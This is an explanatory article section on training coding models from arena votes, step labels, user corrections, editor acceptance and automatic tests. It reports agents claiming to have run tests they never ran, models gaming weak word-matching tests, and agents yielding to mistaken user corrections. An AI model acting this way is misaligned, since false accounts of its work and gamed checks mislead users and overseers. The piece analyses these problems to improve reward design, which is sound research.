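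Hidden faults are the most serious problem, because collecting more votes can make it worse. Suppose one agent reports that all tests passed without having run any, and another reports that it couldn't run them. Voters who don't check will probably prefer the first report. A reward model trained on those votes with only the reports as input will then learn to reward the false claim. Adding the full trace to the input doesn't solve the problem by itself. The reward model could detect that the agent never ran a test, but the votes wouldn't train it to lower the reward.

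This could happen on real platforms, since Arena found that even leading agents sometimes claim to have run checks that they didn't run. Before training on such votes, a developer could compare the claims in each winning report with the trace and remove the pairs where any claim is false.

### Step labels, corrections, acceptance and tests

Developers can use other kinds of feedback alongside votes or instead of them.

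| Feedback | What it adds to a vote | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels | They show where a run went wrong | People need a long time to write them |
| User corrections | They show what was wrong, in the user's own words | The user may be mistaken |
| Acceptance in the editor | It arrives in large numbers and judges the current model | Accepted code may fail later |
| Automatic tests | They catch faults that users don't see | They cover only what someone thought to test |

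Step labels most directly address credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps led to an agent's success or failure. If people label each of 20 steps and only one failed, training can discourage that step and encourage the other 19. BrowserArena's labels record whether each step achieved the agent's own goal, but people would also need to label whether it helped with the user's task.

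Users write corrections anyway, so providing them takes no extra work. If a user says "the tip is wrong" after the third response, the mistake is probably in that response or shortly before it. The faulty and corrected versions also make a good training pair because they share the same request and user. A developer would have to leave out cases where the agent was right but gave in, or the model would learn to give in more often.

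The maker of the code editor Cursor has published an account of training its completion model online, which means updating it repeatedly from how users respond to its latest suggestions. This avoids the problem of old data, because the model learns from suggestions that it has just made itself. It can also teach a model when to suggest nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one costs 1 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

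3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

The model then does best by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. It can't learn this from arena votes, because the platform shows two outputs whether or not the user wanted any. But acceptance doesn't show whether a different suggestion would have been better, and a model may learn to offer short, obvious completions that people accept but that help them little.

Automatic tests are the best of these at catching hidden faults, if they are well written. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of programs for one task, so a test that checks for particular words in the code will eventually reward a program that contains those words but doesn't work. The poor tests that the coding agent wrote for *EDIT-Bench* would have had this flaw.

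A single reward can also combine tests and preferences. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* describes a model that writes programs to draw pictures. A basic check that the program runs, paints something and doesn't cheat makes up 5% of the reward, and a term for code length another 5%. An AI judge that compares the picture with reference pictures makes up 60%, and a model of people's taste in images the remaining 30%. The reward doesn't use arena votes, but it shows how a coding model can learn from how its program's output looks.

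Those weights suit watercolours, where a strange result harms nobody. For a bill-splitting page, a developer could give no reward to any version that fails a test of its arithmetic and use preferences only to choose between versions that pass, so that an attractive design could never make up for a wrong total.

To find out what the votes add, researchers could train three copies of one coding model: one on tests, one on votes and one on both. They could then compare the copies on tests not used in training, and ask programmers who don't use Arena to work with each copy for a few weeks. If the copy trained on both passed as many tests as the copy trained only on tests, and programmers kept more of its code, the votes would have made the model more useful to programmers, beyond any improvement in its ranking.
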